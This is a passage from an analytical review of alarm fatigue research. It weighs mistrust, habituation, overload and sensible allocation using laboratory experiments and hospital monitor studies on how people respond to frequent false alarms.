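A real check can take much longer than eight seconds. In their third experiment, Manzey and colleagues lengthened a full check to about 14 seconds by making students inspect both the temperature and the pressure of a container. The 60 students, 12 at each PPV, checked slightly fewer alarms than participants did in the second experiment, but the pattern across PPVs was much the same, and only three students ignored more than 80% of alarms.

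The fourth experiment, with another 60 students, went back to the eight-second check and added a third task, replacing the coolant in parts of the plant by opening and closing valves in the right order. Each cycle took at least 40 seconds. With this extra task, checking remained the most common response only at PPVs of 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.1, students ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90%. At 0.7, they mostly complied without checking.

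| Experiment | Time per check | Other tasks | Most common response at PPV 0.1 | Most common response at PPV 0.7 | Ignored over 90% of alarms at PPV 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 seconds | ordering | check | check | 0 of 16 |
| 3 | about 14 seconds | ordering | check | check | at most 1 of 12 |
| 4 | about 8 seconds | ordering and coolant | ignore | comply | 3 of 12 |

As in the earlier worked example, accuracy did not reveal the problem, because the share of correct decisions in the fourth experiment was again highest at a PPV of 0.1.

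Only the third task brought widespread ignoring back, although it and the longer check increased the points students gave up with each check by similar amounts. The longer check took about 75% more time, and the third task raised what students earned from their other work by about 85%, from 88 points per block to 163. The lost points alone therefore don't seem to explain the ignoring, and perhaps keeping track of three tasks is itself a strain. With 12 students per group, though, the difference between the two experiments could partly be chance.

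Other research also found that workload matters. Manzey and colleagues report that *Behavioural implications of alarm mistrust as a function of task workload* (Bliss and Dunn, 2000) found a stronger cry-wolf effect when people had more to do. They also cite two studies in which busier people complied more often with moderately reliable (60% to 70%) decision aids. Schuler and Yang note that in one of these, by McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2011), workload affected compliance among younger adults but not older ones. The students in the Berlin experiments were about 26 on average, so an older workforce might react differently to a heavier workload.

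### How far the laboratory results carry over

The check in the Berlin experiments was always right, and the students knew it, but few real checks are that reliable. A patient can look well when a nurse checks and still have an intermittent heart rhythm disturbance, and an engineer who looks at a second gauge may be looking at another faulty sensor. In the worked example with 99 true alarms, an operator who checked every alarm would still miss about five true ones if the check wrongly cleared one true alarm in 20. Manzey and colleagues say it is unknown how much uncertainty a check must remove before people bother to use it.

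Some evidence suggests that an imperfect check still helps. Wiczorek and Manzey describe an experiment by Bustamante (2008) in which people with ordinary two-state alarms made better decisions when they had extra information, even though it always left at least 12% uncertainty. We can't tell from this result whether they would keep checking for months.

True alarms were also far more common than in most workplaces. At the lowest PPV, 5% of containers were faulty, and a student who checked every alarm found a faulty one about once in ten checks, often enough to show that checking was worthwhile. None of the Berlin experiments tested a PPV as low as 1%, at which about two in three runs of 42 alarms would contain no true alarm, and a person could check every alarm in a session without finding a fault.

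In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton and colleagues studied rarer targets, asking people to pick out alarms of interest that made up 2%, 6% or 10% of those on display. Alarms arrived every one, four or eight seconds. The speed affected how well people detected the targets, but the share of targets made no difference. This is mildly encouraging about rare events, but the task was to sort through the alarms, so it tested whether people can find the important ones, not whether they would choose to look when they had other work to do.

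People can start checking alarms less often within about a quarter of an hour. Schuler and Yang had 41 students steer a marker with a joystick while an automatic aid warned of people in photographs from a simulated drone. Students could switch screens to look at the photographs, but then couldn't see the steering task. The aid gave 30 alarms in 100 ten-second trials, and 21 were true, a PPV of 70%. Nobody told the students this figure, but they received feedback after every trial. They complied with 29% of alarms without looking at the photographs in the first quarter of the session, and with 54% in the last quarter. By then about 15 students were complying with more than 90% of alarms without looking, up from four at the start. Their steering improved and their detection scores hardly changed, so they had little reason to go back to checking.

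At that PPV, people who stop checking tend to follow the alarm, which does not usually cause a miss. If an alarm were nearly always false, experience would encourage people to ignore it, so learning to stop checking would be dangerous. The second Berlin experiment found no such shift at low PPVs, but it lasted only two blocks. An operator who checks the same kind of alarm every day for a year learns much more about how rarely a check finds a real problem.

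The participants were students with only a small bonus at stake. A professional who could face an inquiry after a miss has a stronger reason to check and may also be better at reading the data, so the experiments could underestimate how much people would check at work. They could also overestimate it, because the students dealt with one alarm at a time and could check it with a few clicks on the same screen. Suppose a nurse hears 200 alarms in a 12-hour shift and needs two minutes to walk to the bed, look at the patient and return. Checking every alarm would take six hours and 40 minutes, so many would go unchecked however willing the nurse was.

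## Do people stop responding from mistrust, habituation, overload or sensible choice?

A nurse who leaves alarms unchecked may have run out of time, learned that the alarms are usually wrong, stopped noticing a familiar sound, or decided that other patients need the time more. There is some evidence for each explanation. Mistrust has the most, partly because laboratory researchers have mostly varied how often alarms are wrong. Studies of people at work seldom separate the four explanations.

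### What each explanation predicts

If the cause is learned mistrust, people find out from experience what share of alarms are true (the positive predictive value, or PPV) and respond less when that share is low. The number of alarms would matter little, so people would ignore ten alarms a day as readily as a thousand if the same share were false.

Habituation means responding less to something because it keeps happening. The usual definition, which *Investigation the role of contrast on habituation and sensitisation effects* quotes, excludes weaker responses caused by tired senses or muscles. Habituation can occur even if every alarm is true, and the response should recover when the alarm's look or sound changes.

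Overload means a person has more alarms and other work than they can handle. True alarms add to the load as much as false ones do, so people respond less as total work rises, regardless of what share of the alarms are true.

The last explanation is that people divide their effort sensibly. They follow something like the cost rule described earlier, and also consider the value of their other work. On this account, ignoring some alarms is a sound decision rather than a failure of attention.

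| Explanation | People respond less when | Could it happen if every alarm were true? |
|---|---|---|
| Learned mistrust | a larger share of alarms is false | no |
| Habituation | the same alarm keeps recurring | yes |
| Overload | alarms and other work add up to too much | yes |
| Reasonable allocation | responding is worth less than other work | yes, if the alarms are trivial |

Suppose one nurse hears 20 alarms in a shift, of which two are true, and another hears 200, of which 180 are true. If mistrust is the cause, the first nurse will ignore a larger share of alarms. If overload or habituation is the cause, the second will. In most workplaces, however, alarms are numerous and mostly false, so all three would lead to a weak response.

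Mistrust and sensible choice are especially hard to tell apart because either would make people respond less as the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are true, falls. If the stakes change but the PPV doesn't, only people who weigh the consequences would respond differently. What people do while the alarm is silent can also differ between the two.

### Compliance and reliance

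Meyer distinguishes compliance, which is responding to an alarm when it sounds, from reliance, which is refraining from action or checking while it is silent. Rationally, compliance should depend on the PPV and reliance on the NPV. If a detector never misses a fault, its silence means there is no fault, however many false alarms it gives. Someone who starts watching the gauges during silences because of those false alarms has come to distrust the whole device, which the evidence doesn't justify.

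Some researchers have found the pattern that Meyer's analysis predicts. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* (2007) says the data tend to support it, with false alarms reducing compliance and misses reducing reliance. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey and Handley likewise say earlier research suggests two independent processes. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they flew a simulated drone and reported results consistent with Meyer's model.

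But two of the same researchers later interpreted that experiment differently. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) pointed out that frequent false alarms had also made people look more at the gauges and less at their other tasks, which only misses should have done. They considered the earlier experiments too small and insensitive to settle the matter, so they ran a new one.

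Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while they monitored a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range. One group had no help. The others had a synthesized voice alarm that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. The gauge failed in 40 of the 80 trials. The alarm prone to false alarms caught all 40 failures but also sounded 32 times when nothing was wrong, so its PPV was 56%. The alarm prone to misses caught only eight failures and gave no false alarms. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

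Students whose alarm was prone to false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with a perfect alarm and 0.37 for those whose alarm was prone to misses. Of the two kinds of error, only false alarms weakened compliance. The cry-wolf effect here was mostly a delay, since students with many false alarms still responded to 93% of the true ones. They also wrongly pressed the key after about a third of the false alarms.

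The researchers measured reliance by students' error on the joystick task in the first seconds of each trial, before any alarm or failure. Average error was 243 for students with many false alarms, 182 for those with many misses, and no more than 131 in the other two groups. The students with many false alarms had no reason to watch the gauge when the alarm was silent, because it never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance.

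Distrust is only one possible reason for this result. The alarm prone to false alarms sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, the perfect one in 40 and the one prone to misses in eight. A student who expects an alarm in nine trials out of ten can sensibly look at the gauge early, to be ready to judge whether it is true. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation but noted that these students were slower to decide, not faster. They also suggested that so many sounds might have disrupted the joystick task, which would be closer to overload than to mistrust.

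### Later tests of the same question

Rice and McCarley (2011), in *Effects of response bias and judgment framing*, tested an automated aid for detecting targets and found the same asymmetry, with false alarms reducing both compliance and reliance and misses reducing only reliance. The difference shrank when the aid's false alarms did not come as explicit messages. Rice and McCarley suggested that false alarms do more damage because people notice them more easily. A miss produces no alert and may go undiscovered.

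Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler made the two errors equally visible in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012). Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred pictures, half of which contained it. Before each picture, a red cue indicated "threat" or a green cue indicated "no threat", and after each answer the students learned whether they had been right. For two groups, the green cues were right 90% of the time and the red cues either 75% or 95%. For the other two groups, the researchers reversed this, holding the red cues at 90% and varying the green ones. The students also completed blocks without cues, so the researchers could measure how far a cue shifted each student's readiness to report a target.

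The reliability of the green cues made no significant difference to how much the red cues influenced students, but the reliability of the red cues had a large effect on how much students relied on the green ones. Students relied on the green cues when the red cues were right 95% of the time, but the green cues had no measurable influence when the red cues were right only 75% of the time, even though the green cues were equally accurate in both cases. The aid with the less reliable red cues also caught slightly more targets, about 92% compared with 89% for the other aid, based on the published predictive values.

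Both kinds of cue were equally visible, so the asymmetry cannot simply come from false alarms being easier to notice. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of missing something than of raising a false alarm, so any doubt about the aid makes them stop trusting its all-clear cues. The students also trusted the aid too little overall, since every group would have done better by following the cues without looking at the pictures. With only 15 students per group, though, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect of misses on compliance.

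A later experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer supports the idea that fear of missing something matters. Seventy-two students did a similar task and could give up two points to look at a picture again. The researchers described the task to some as cancer screening and to others as sorting two types of tissue. Students whose aid was prone to false alarms rechecked both kinds of cue often in the cancer version and much less often in the tissue version. A right answer earned ten points and a wrong one lost ten in both versions, so the students must have been responding to the harm they imagined. Mistrust alone cannot explain this, but reasonable allocation can if people care about more than their score.

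The asymmetry doesn't always appear. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, tried to reproduce it in a simulated baggage-screening task. People reported targets faster with an aid prone to misses than with one prone to false alarms, but there was no general difference between the two errors' effects on speed or accuracy.

Few dispute that false alarms weaken compliance. They probably also weaken reliance in some conditions, but the experiments were small and at least one attempt to repeat the result failed. Weaker reliance can be useful, since a person who keeps watching the gauges may catch a fault that the detector misses. But it removes much of the reason for having an alarm, which is to free people to do something else.

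### How distrust spreads between alarms

A single unreliable alarm can lower people's trust in the reliable ones around it. Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, asked people to monitor eight gauges for failures. Each gauge had its own automated aid. Seven aids were perfect, and the eighth was right 70% of the time, with either only false alarms or only misses. Both kinds of error made people depend less on the seven perfect aids, but false alarms had a larger effect and reduced both compliance and reliance.

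Eight gauges make a stronger test than two, because with two, one bad aid is half the system. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) reports that the effect also appeared in earlier experiments with two and four gauges. Information about the aids does not fully prevent the effect. In a four-gauge experiment, people who were given information and feedback about the aids performed better overall but still largely treated them as one system (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011, *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*).

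Rice and colleagues also ran two online surveys, one with 94 people about an imagined flight and one with 120 people about an imagined rental car. Some participants read that the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, or that the car's low-fuel light came on when the tank was almost full. They reported less trust in unrelated equipment, such as the landing gear or the antilock brakes, than people who read the same story without the failure. People who most disliked automation failures lost the most trust.

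These answers show how people expect to feel but don't show how they would act. They may also be reasonable, because an airline that neglects its oxygen masks may neglect its landing gear. The gauge experiments are better evidence of unjustified mistrust because the perfect aids gave people no such reason to doubt them. If the same thing happens in hospitals, repairing one notoriously bad alarm might also improve how staff respond to the others, but none of these experiments tested a repair.

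### Habituation to security warnings

Computer security warnings are useful for studying habituation because most people have seen the same few warnings many times. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, scanned the brains of 22 people as they looked at pictures of computer screens for three seconds each. Twenty pictures were security warnings and 20 were ordinary software screens, and each appeared six times in random order. Another 20 software screens appeared once, to check for general tiredness. To keep people attentive, the researchers asked them whether each picture was common or uncommon in their experience.

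Activity declined steadily over the six viewings in 13 brain regions, including areas that process images. It rose in two others, which are part of a network that other researchers have linked to inattention and mind wandering. Some regions responded more strongly to warnings than to ordinary screens, but their responses to both declined at about the same rate. The warnings' threatening content therefore did not prevent habituation.

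Mistrust can hardly explain this decline, because no warning in the scanner turned out to be true or false. But participants didn't have to decide whether to obey the warnings either, and their weaker brain activity might mean only that they recognized a familiar picture with less effort. The review *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* reports that the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to two within three exposures. This drop might also reflect familiarity, because a person who has read a message twice needs less time to know what it is about.

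Field evidence is harder to interpret. Kirwan and colleagues cite a study of web browsers in which people were least likely to heed warnings about the most common kind of security-connection error. The researchers took this as a sign of "warning fatigue". But people may also have often found those warnings harmless, in which case mistrust would explain the result equally well. Kirwan and colleagues point out that computer security researchers have often inferred habituation without measuring it.

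Habituation, like distrust, may also spread to new warnings. *When information security depends on font size* cites research suggesting that people can be habituated to a warning they have never seen if it looks like notifications they already know. Overload also affects how people respond to security warnings. *Organizational science and cybersecurity* cites a study in which employees often disregarded warnings that interrupted another mental task. This doesn't require repetition, since even a first warning can interrupt someone.

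### Overload and habituation in a clinic

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues compared two of the explanations using records from a network of health centres in and around New York City. Over three and a half years, the centres' software showed 112 doctors and nurse practitioners almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, and about 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

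If overload was the cause, clinicians with more work, more complicated patients or more uninformative alerts should have accepted fewer alerts. The researchers could not judge the value of each of more than a million alerts, so they used repeats as a measure of uninformative alerts. They counted an alert as a repeat if the clinician had already received it about the same patient in the same year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats. If habituation, which the researchers called desensitization, was the cause, clinicians should have accepted a new reminder often at first and then less often over time.

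Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. Acceptance fell by another 10% for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. Clinicians who received more reminders per visit than the median accepted about 16% of them, and the rest accepted about 27%. The number of visits per year made no difference. Among 46 clinicians, acceptance of six new reminders did not decline over the months studied.

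Ancker and colleagues read this as support for overload from frequent and repeated alerts, though not from workload as such, and as no evidence of desensitization. The study is valuable because it used a large record of actual decisions, but it leaves room for other readings:

- Visits per year is a weak measure of how busy somebody is. A part-time clinician with few visits a year may still have hectic days.
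- Ignoring reminders may cause repeats, as well as the reverse. If a clinician ignores a reminder about a flu vaccine, the patient stays unvaccinated and the software will probably show it again. Clinicians who accept few reminders would then accumulate more of them.
- Ancker and colleagues counted repeats towards overload because dismissing them takes effort. But they chose repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts, and people who learn that alerts are uninformative are also showing mistrust.
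- The clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year. If habituation carries over to similar-looking messages, a new reminder may have had no fresh response to lose. Monthly averages could also hide a decline over the first few viewings.

Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which also fits overload poorly. Nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as doctors to accept a drug alert, a difference that none of the four explanations obviously predicts. Both groups accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so no cause could have lowered the rate by much.

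Other studies of clinical software also conflict. Ancker and colleagues cite one in which clinicians overrode a smaller share of alerts after the hospital removed irrelevant ones. They also cite an influential review that found no relation between the number of alerts and the share overridden. In another study, clinicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. That looks like habituation, though the clinicians may also have learned that the alerts seldom helped them.

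### How sensible are people's choices?

People adjust to the quality of an alarm and to the consequences of their errors. Getty's participants chose near-optimal strategies, and Manzey's students checked less when checking had greater downsides for them. Sensible choice explains both results without any fatigue.

Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, tracked the eyes of students who monitored engine gauges while doing two other tasks. Four of the five groups had an alarm that never went off falsely and caught between about 69% and 94% of failures, depending on the group. All four detected failures better than the group without an alarm. But students with the least reliable alarm had to work harder at watching the gauges and did relatively worse at one of their other tasks.

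People can also compensate too much. Onnasch and colleagues cite a review of 22 studies in which people with automated aids performed worse than people without them when the aid's reliability was below about 70%. Someone who allocated effort perfectly could always ignore a bad aid and do as well as without it, as long as ignoring it took no time or effort.

False alarms can, however, overload even people who have sensibly decided to ignore them. A person who has interrupted a task must find their place again, even if they dismiss the alarm at once. Colcombe (2006), in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations*, ran four experiments with a cockpit display that warned of nearby aircraft. When the aid gave more false alarms, people did worse at steering and memory tasks unrelated to the traffic. Sounds in particular pulled attention quickly towards the traffic display.

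Sensible choice doesn't explain why people stop relying on an accurate green cue because the red one is often wrong, or why they distrust seven perfect aids because an eighth is unreliable. It also doesn't explain why participants in Meyer's experiment kept responding to warnings that carried no information. People seem to choose broadly sensibly, but their general feelings about a device also influence them.

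### Why questionnaires cannot separate the causes

Many health care studies ask staff whether they suffer from alarm fatigue. If a nurse agrees that there are too many alarms and that they are tiring, that answer fits all four explanations. The nurse may mean that the alarms are usually wrong, that they arrive faster than anyone could answer them, or that they interrupt more important work. People also can't reliably report their own habituation, because they don't know about the alarms they failed to notice.

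In interviews reported in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), hospital staff used the term "alert fatigue" broadly, connecting it with irrelevant alerts, bad timing, lack of time and too much information. Some reported less fatigue from alerts of little use. One explained that there was no fatigue because staff did not rely on the alerts. A questionnaire would record that person as free of alert fatigue, even though they had stopped depending on them.

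Researchers also sometimes combine the causes. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) treats alert fatigue as a "unified construct" that covers both frequent overrides and a shift to less careful thinking. It credits this view to Ancker and colleagues, but they had described two separate mechanisms so that they could test them against each other. A combined definition may be good enough for measuring how widespread the problem is, but a hospital can't use it to work out what to change.

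### Why the cause matters

Suppose a nurse hears 100 alarms in a shift, ten of them true, and has time to answer 50. If the hospital adds a second nurse and divides the alarms equally, each nurse hears 50 and can answer them all, so neither is overloaded. But 90% of the alarms are still false, so if the first nurse was ignoring them out of mistrust, the second will probably learn to do the same.

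If the hospital instead removes 50 of the false alarms, the one nurse hears 50 and the PPV doubles to 20%. This helps with both problems, which is one reason why removing false alarms is an attractive remedy. It works less well where most alarms are true but trivial. If only ten of the 100 alarms were false, removing all ten would raise the PPV to 100% but still leave 90 alarms for a nurse who can answer 50. The hospital would then need fewer alarms in total, more staff or quicker responses.

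Changing an alarm's sound or appearance might counteract habituation for a time, but it would not reduce justified mistrust. If staff are already dividing their effort well, telling them to answer every alarm could make patients less safe, because it would take time from work that protects them better.

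## What do studies of hospital alarms show?

Most alarms from hospital monitors call for no treatment, and nurses who are out of the room often take several minutes to respond. It is less certain that the unnecessary alarms cause the slow responses. A video study at a children's hospital in Philadelphia found that nurses responded more slowly after many alarms that required no action, but a larger study by the same team found no such effect.

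### How a bedside monitor produces alarms

A bedside monitor measures the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the patient's body and displays it as an electrocardiogram (ECG). It measures blood oxygen with a light sensor on the skin and can also track breathing and blood pressure. It gives an alarm when a measurement crosses a set limit, when its software detects an abnormal heart rhythm, or when it loses a usable signal.

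For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) stored everything that the monitors recorded in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013. Some of their examples show that ordinary movement can set off an alarm. Brushing one's teeth shakes the electrodes, which can make the ECG look like ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes deadly heart rhythm. The electrodes gave seven views of the heart, and in one false alarm six showed the apparent emergency while the seventh showed a normal heartbeat. The bedside screen routinely displayed only two views, neither of them the normal one, so a nurse who checked the alarm against the screen could have wrongly confirmed it.

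Signal problems, such as loose sensors and dried-out electrodes, also caused about 790,000 alarms in the month, nearly a third of the total, though most appeared only as silent text. These technical alarms can still matter because if the interference lasts, the monitor stops checking for abnormal rhythms, including lethal ones.

Alarm limits can cause excessive alarms when nobody adjusts them to the patient. One patient had persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, while the monitor's upper limit was 130. The monitor gave 15,433 alarms for the high rate and another 15,296 for the atrial fibrillation, about 211 an hour for six days, and the nurse did not change the settings. The hospital had lowered the upper limit from the manufacturer's default of 150 and added a beep to the atrial fibrillation message, which was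 silent by default. These changes probably caused most of this patient's audible alarms.

### An alarm every eight minutes

Over the 31 days, Drew and colleagues counted 2,558,760 alarms from 461 patients in 77 beds. Only 381,560 of them made a sound, but that still came to 187 a day for each occupied bed, or one every eight minutes. (Dividing by all 77 beds would give 160.)

Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms of six types that the hospital considered important enough to sound aloud. They looked at all seven ECG views and, when needed, at blood pressure, oxygen readings and medical records. They judged 88.8% of the alarms false. When pairs of them rated the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95%.

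| Alarm | Number checked | Share false |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (the heart quivers instead of pumping) | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause of three seconds | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | 4,361 | 95% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (a very slow rhythm) | 1,260 | 97% |

One patient produced 5,725 of these alarms, or 45%. This patient's heartbeats looked very small in six of the seven ECG views, so the software undercounted them, although the seventh view showed them clearly. But the overall result does not depend on this patient. Even if all 5,725 alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

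Many of the true alarms needed no treatment either. Of the 502 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device quickly ended each episode. Only 12 of the other 168 lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend drug treatment. All 12 were life-threatening. They occurred in six patients. Five of the six died, including three who had orders not to resuscitate. Roughly one in 300 of all ventricular tachycardia alarms, true and false, signalled an emergency of this kind.

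### Why the published percentages vary

The 88.8% false-alarm rate applies only to six types of alarm, which made up 0.5% of the month's total. Nobody checked whether the other 2.5 million alarms were true, so the figure does not measure how often hospital alarms in general are false.

Other percentages look similar but measure something else. The Joint Commission's *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013) estimates that 85% to 99% of alarms require no clinical intervention. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* puts the share of alarms that are false at 86% to 99.5%. Klopfenstein and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 23% of intensive care alarms were actionable.

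The first Philadelphia study, *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015), shows how much the choice of measure matters. The researchers judged whether each alarm about a patient's condition was valid, meaning that it correctly described the patient, and whether it was actionable, meaning that it led to treatment or a consultation, or should have.

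| Alarms about a patient's condition | Not valid | Nonactionable |
|---|---|---|
| Children's intensive care (1,014 alarms) | 24% | 87% |
| Children's general ward (1,431 alarms) | 61% | 99% |

About three-quarters of the intensive care alarms were valid, but only about one in eight required action. The gap was widest for heart-rate alarms, of which 95% were valid but only 1% required action.

The results also depend on whether researchers include technical alarms. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, found that about 85% of 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments were technical. A percentage calculated without technical alarms would therefore leave out most of the alarms that staff hear.

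A few patients can account for a large share of the alarms in a small study. One child in Philadelphia set off 1,430 alarms in five hours, more than a quarter of all those recorded, and the researchers left that child out of their analysis. They had also approached nurses whose patients had high alarm rates, because they wanted to study responses rather than estimate how many alarms a typical patient has.

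### Do nurses respond more slowly after many useless alarms?

Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children, half in intensive care and half on a general ward, for a total of 210 hours. Up to six cameras in each room recorded the patient, the monitor, and the doors and windows. The researchers analysed 647 potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room, and timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in after each one. They compared these times with the number of nonactionable alarms from the same child in the previous two hours.

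| Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

In intensive care, the median response time rose tenfold from the lowest group to the highest. On the ward, the median was shortest in the group with the most alarms, but the slowest responses in that group took much longer. The researchers' statistical model gave typical ward times of 7.7, 11.5 and 15.6 minutes. That rise comes partly from the shape of the curve they chose, since staff answered half of the alarms in the top group within 8.3 minutes. The top groups were small, with 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward,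 and may represent only a few children.

The differences between groups are unlikely to be due to chance alone, but they could have causes other than alarm fatigue. The sample was too small for the researchers to adjust for the nurse's workload or the child's age and illness. A child who sets off many alarms may have a nurse who is busy for other reasons. Slow responses could also increase the number of nonactionable alarms, because a monitor with a loose sensor keeps sounding until the nurse refits it.

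Counting alarms from the same child raises another difficulty, because a nurse may have good reason to respond slowly to that child. If a baby kicks off the oxygen sensor every few minutes, the nurse learns that this baby's alarms mean very little and finishes giving another child medicine before going to look. Alarm fatigue would be more worrying if the nurse also became slower to respond to the child next door, but the study did not measure that.

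Filming could have changed the nurses' behaviour too, although only four of the 36 said they had responded faster because of the cameras. Bonafide and colleagues concluded that their results were consistent with alarm fatigue, and that other explanations needed testing in a larger study.

### The larger study

The team then filmed 38 nurses and 100 children on one medical unit for 551 hours between July 2014 and November 2015. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the monitors produced 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable, or one in 235. This was about one actionable alarm every 11 hours of filming. This time the researchers had enough data to consider many influences together, and they found that the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours did not affect response time.

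Other things did. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes overall, and it varied as follows:

| Circumstance | Response time | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 min | 10.4 min for other alarms |
| Nurse caring for one patient | 3.5 min | 10.6 min for nurses with more patients |
| Nurse with less than a year's experience | 4.4 min | 8.8 min for more experienced nurses |
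| Child on the complex care service | 5.3 min | 11.1 min for other children |
| Earlier alarm had needed intervention | 5.5 min | 10.7 min if none had |
| No family in the room | 6.3 min | 11.7 min with family present |

Nurses also responded slightly more slowly with each hour of a shift, according to *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia.

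Much of this behavior looks sensible, and the nurses seem to have followed something like the cost rule described earlier. They went quickly to alarms that would be disastrous if true, and to children whose earlier alarms had been serious. They may have counted on parents to call if something was wrong. If they had gone only by how much they trusted an alarm, they would not have hurried to lethal-rhythm alarms, which are often false. The 2015 study had only five of these, and none was valid.

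Nurses with one patient responded three times as fast as those with more. Overload may explain the difference, but hospitals also tend to assign a nurse to a single child when that child is very ill, which gives the nurse another reason to respond quickly.

The difference between new and experienced nurses is harder to interpret. The study found no effect from nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours, but years of them may still dull a nurse's response. Experienced nurses may also be better at judging which alarms can wait, or new nurses may be more afraid of making a mistake.

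The average response time for actionable alarms was under a minute. Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* quotes Christopher Bonafide, who led the research, as saying that the nurses' "intuition was correct". But there were at most 50 such alarms, and the response time may partly determine which alarms are counted as actionable. A nurse who arrives within a minute of a brief drop in oxygen may give treatment, which makes the alarm actionable. After ten minutes the child may have recovered unaided, and the same alarm could seem never to have needed a response. Including alarms that *should* have led to treatment, as the team did in 2015, reduces this problem but relies on reviewers to recognise them on video.

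In a commentary on the study, Azizeh Sowan and Charles Reed were less reassured. They called the response times "astonishing" for a leading children's hospital and expected worse at hospitals with fewer resources. Their concern is reasonable even if the nurses predicted all 50 actionable alarms well, because 50 is too few to show how often such judgement fails. If nurses misjudged one serious alarm in 100, a sample of 50 would more likely than not include no misjudged alarms.

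The two studies do not establish that recent nonactionable alarms cause slow responses. The association appeared in the smaller study, which did not adjust for workload, but not in the larger one, which did. Bonafide and colleagues cite another study, of adults recovering from orthopaedic surgery, in which nurses took longer to answer oxygen alarms from the quarter of patients who had the most alarms. This does not establish causation either, because patients with many alarms differ from other patients in many ways. Better evidence would come from changing only the alarms. Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018) did this in a simulator, in *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, and saw staff answer a larger share of alarms. For real wards, Klopfenstein and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was still unknown whether making alarms more informative reduces fatigue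 or improves responses.

### Newer evidence from Sweden and Kenya

In the Swedish emergency departments, an alarm occurred on average every 30 seconds at the two larger hospitals and every two minutes at the rural one. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most severe alarms and 132 seconds to confirm less severe ones. Confirming an alarm means acknowledging it on the monitor, so it does not show whether anybody assessed the patient, though staff had to confirm the most severe alarms at the bedside.

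Staff were slower in hours with more alarms, but only slightly slower for severe ones. There were about 250 more technical alarms an hour in the afternoon than at 5 a.m. Johansson and colleagues estimate that this many extra alarms would add about two seconds to the median time for a severe alarm and 52 seconds for a less severe one. This suggests that staff under pressure prioritize the most severe alarms. The researchers could not determine whether false alarms caused the delays, because they could not tell true alarms from false ones, and busy hours bring more patients as well as more alarms.

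In interviews with 20 staff members, almost everyone thought the whole team shared responsibility for alarms, but nobody had the job of watching the central screens. The timings could not have shown this problem. One doctor described alarms going unanswered because each person assumed someone else would respond. A nurse compared the situation to the boy who cried wolf. Both could be right, but reducing false alarms would help only with the problem the nurse described.

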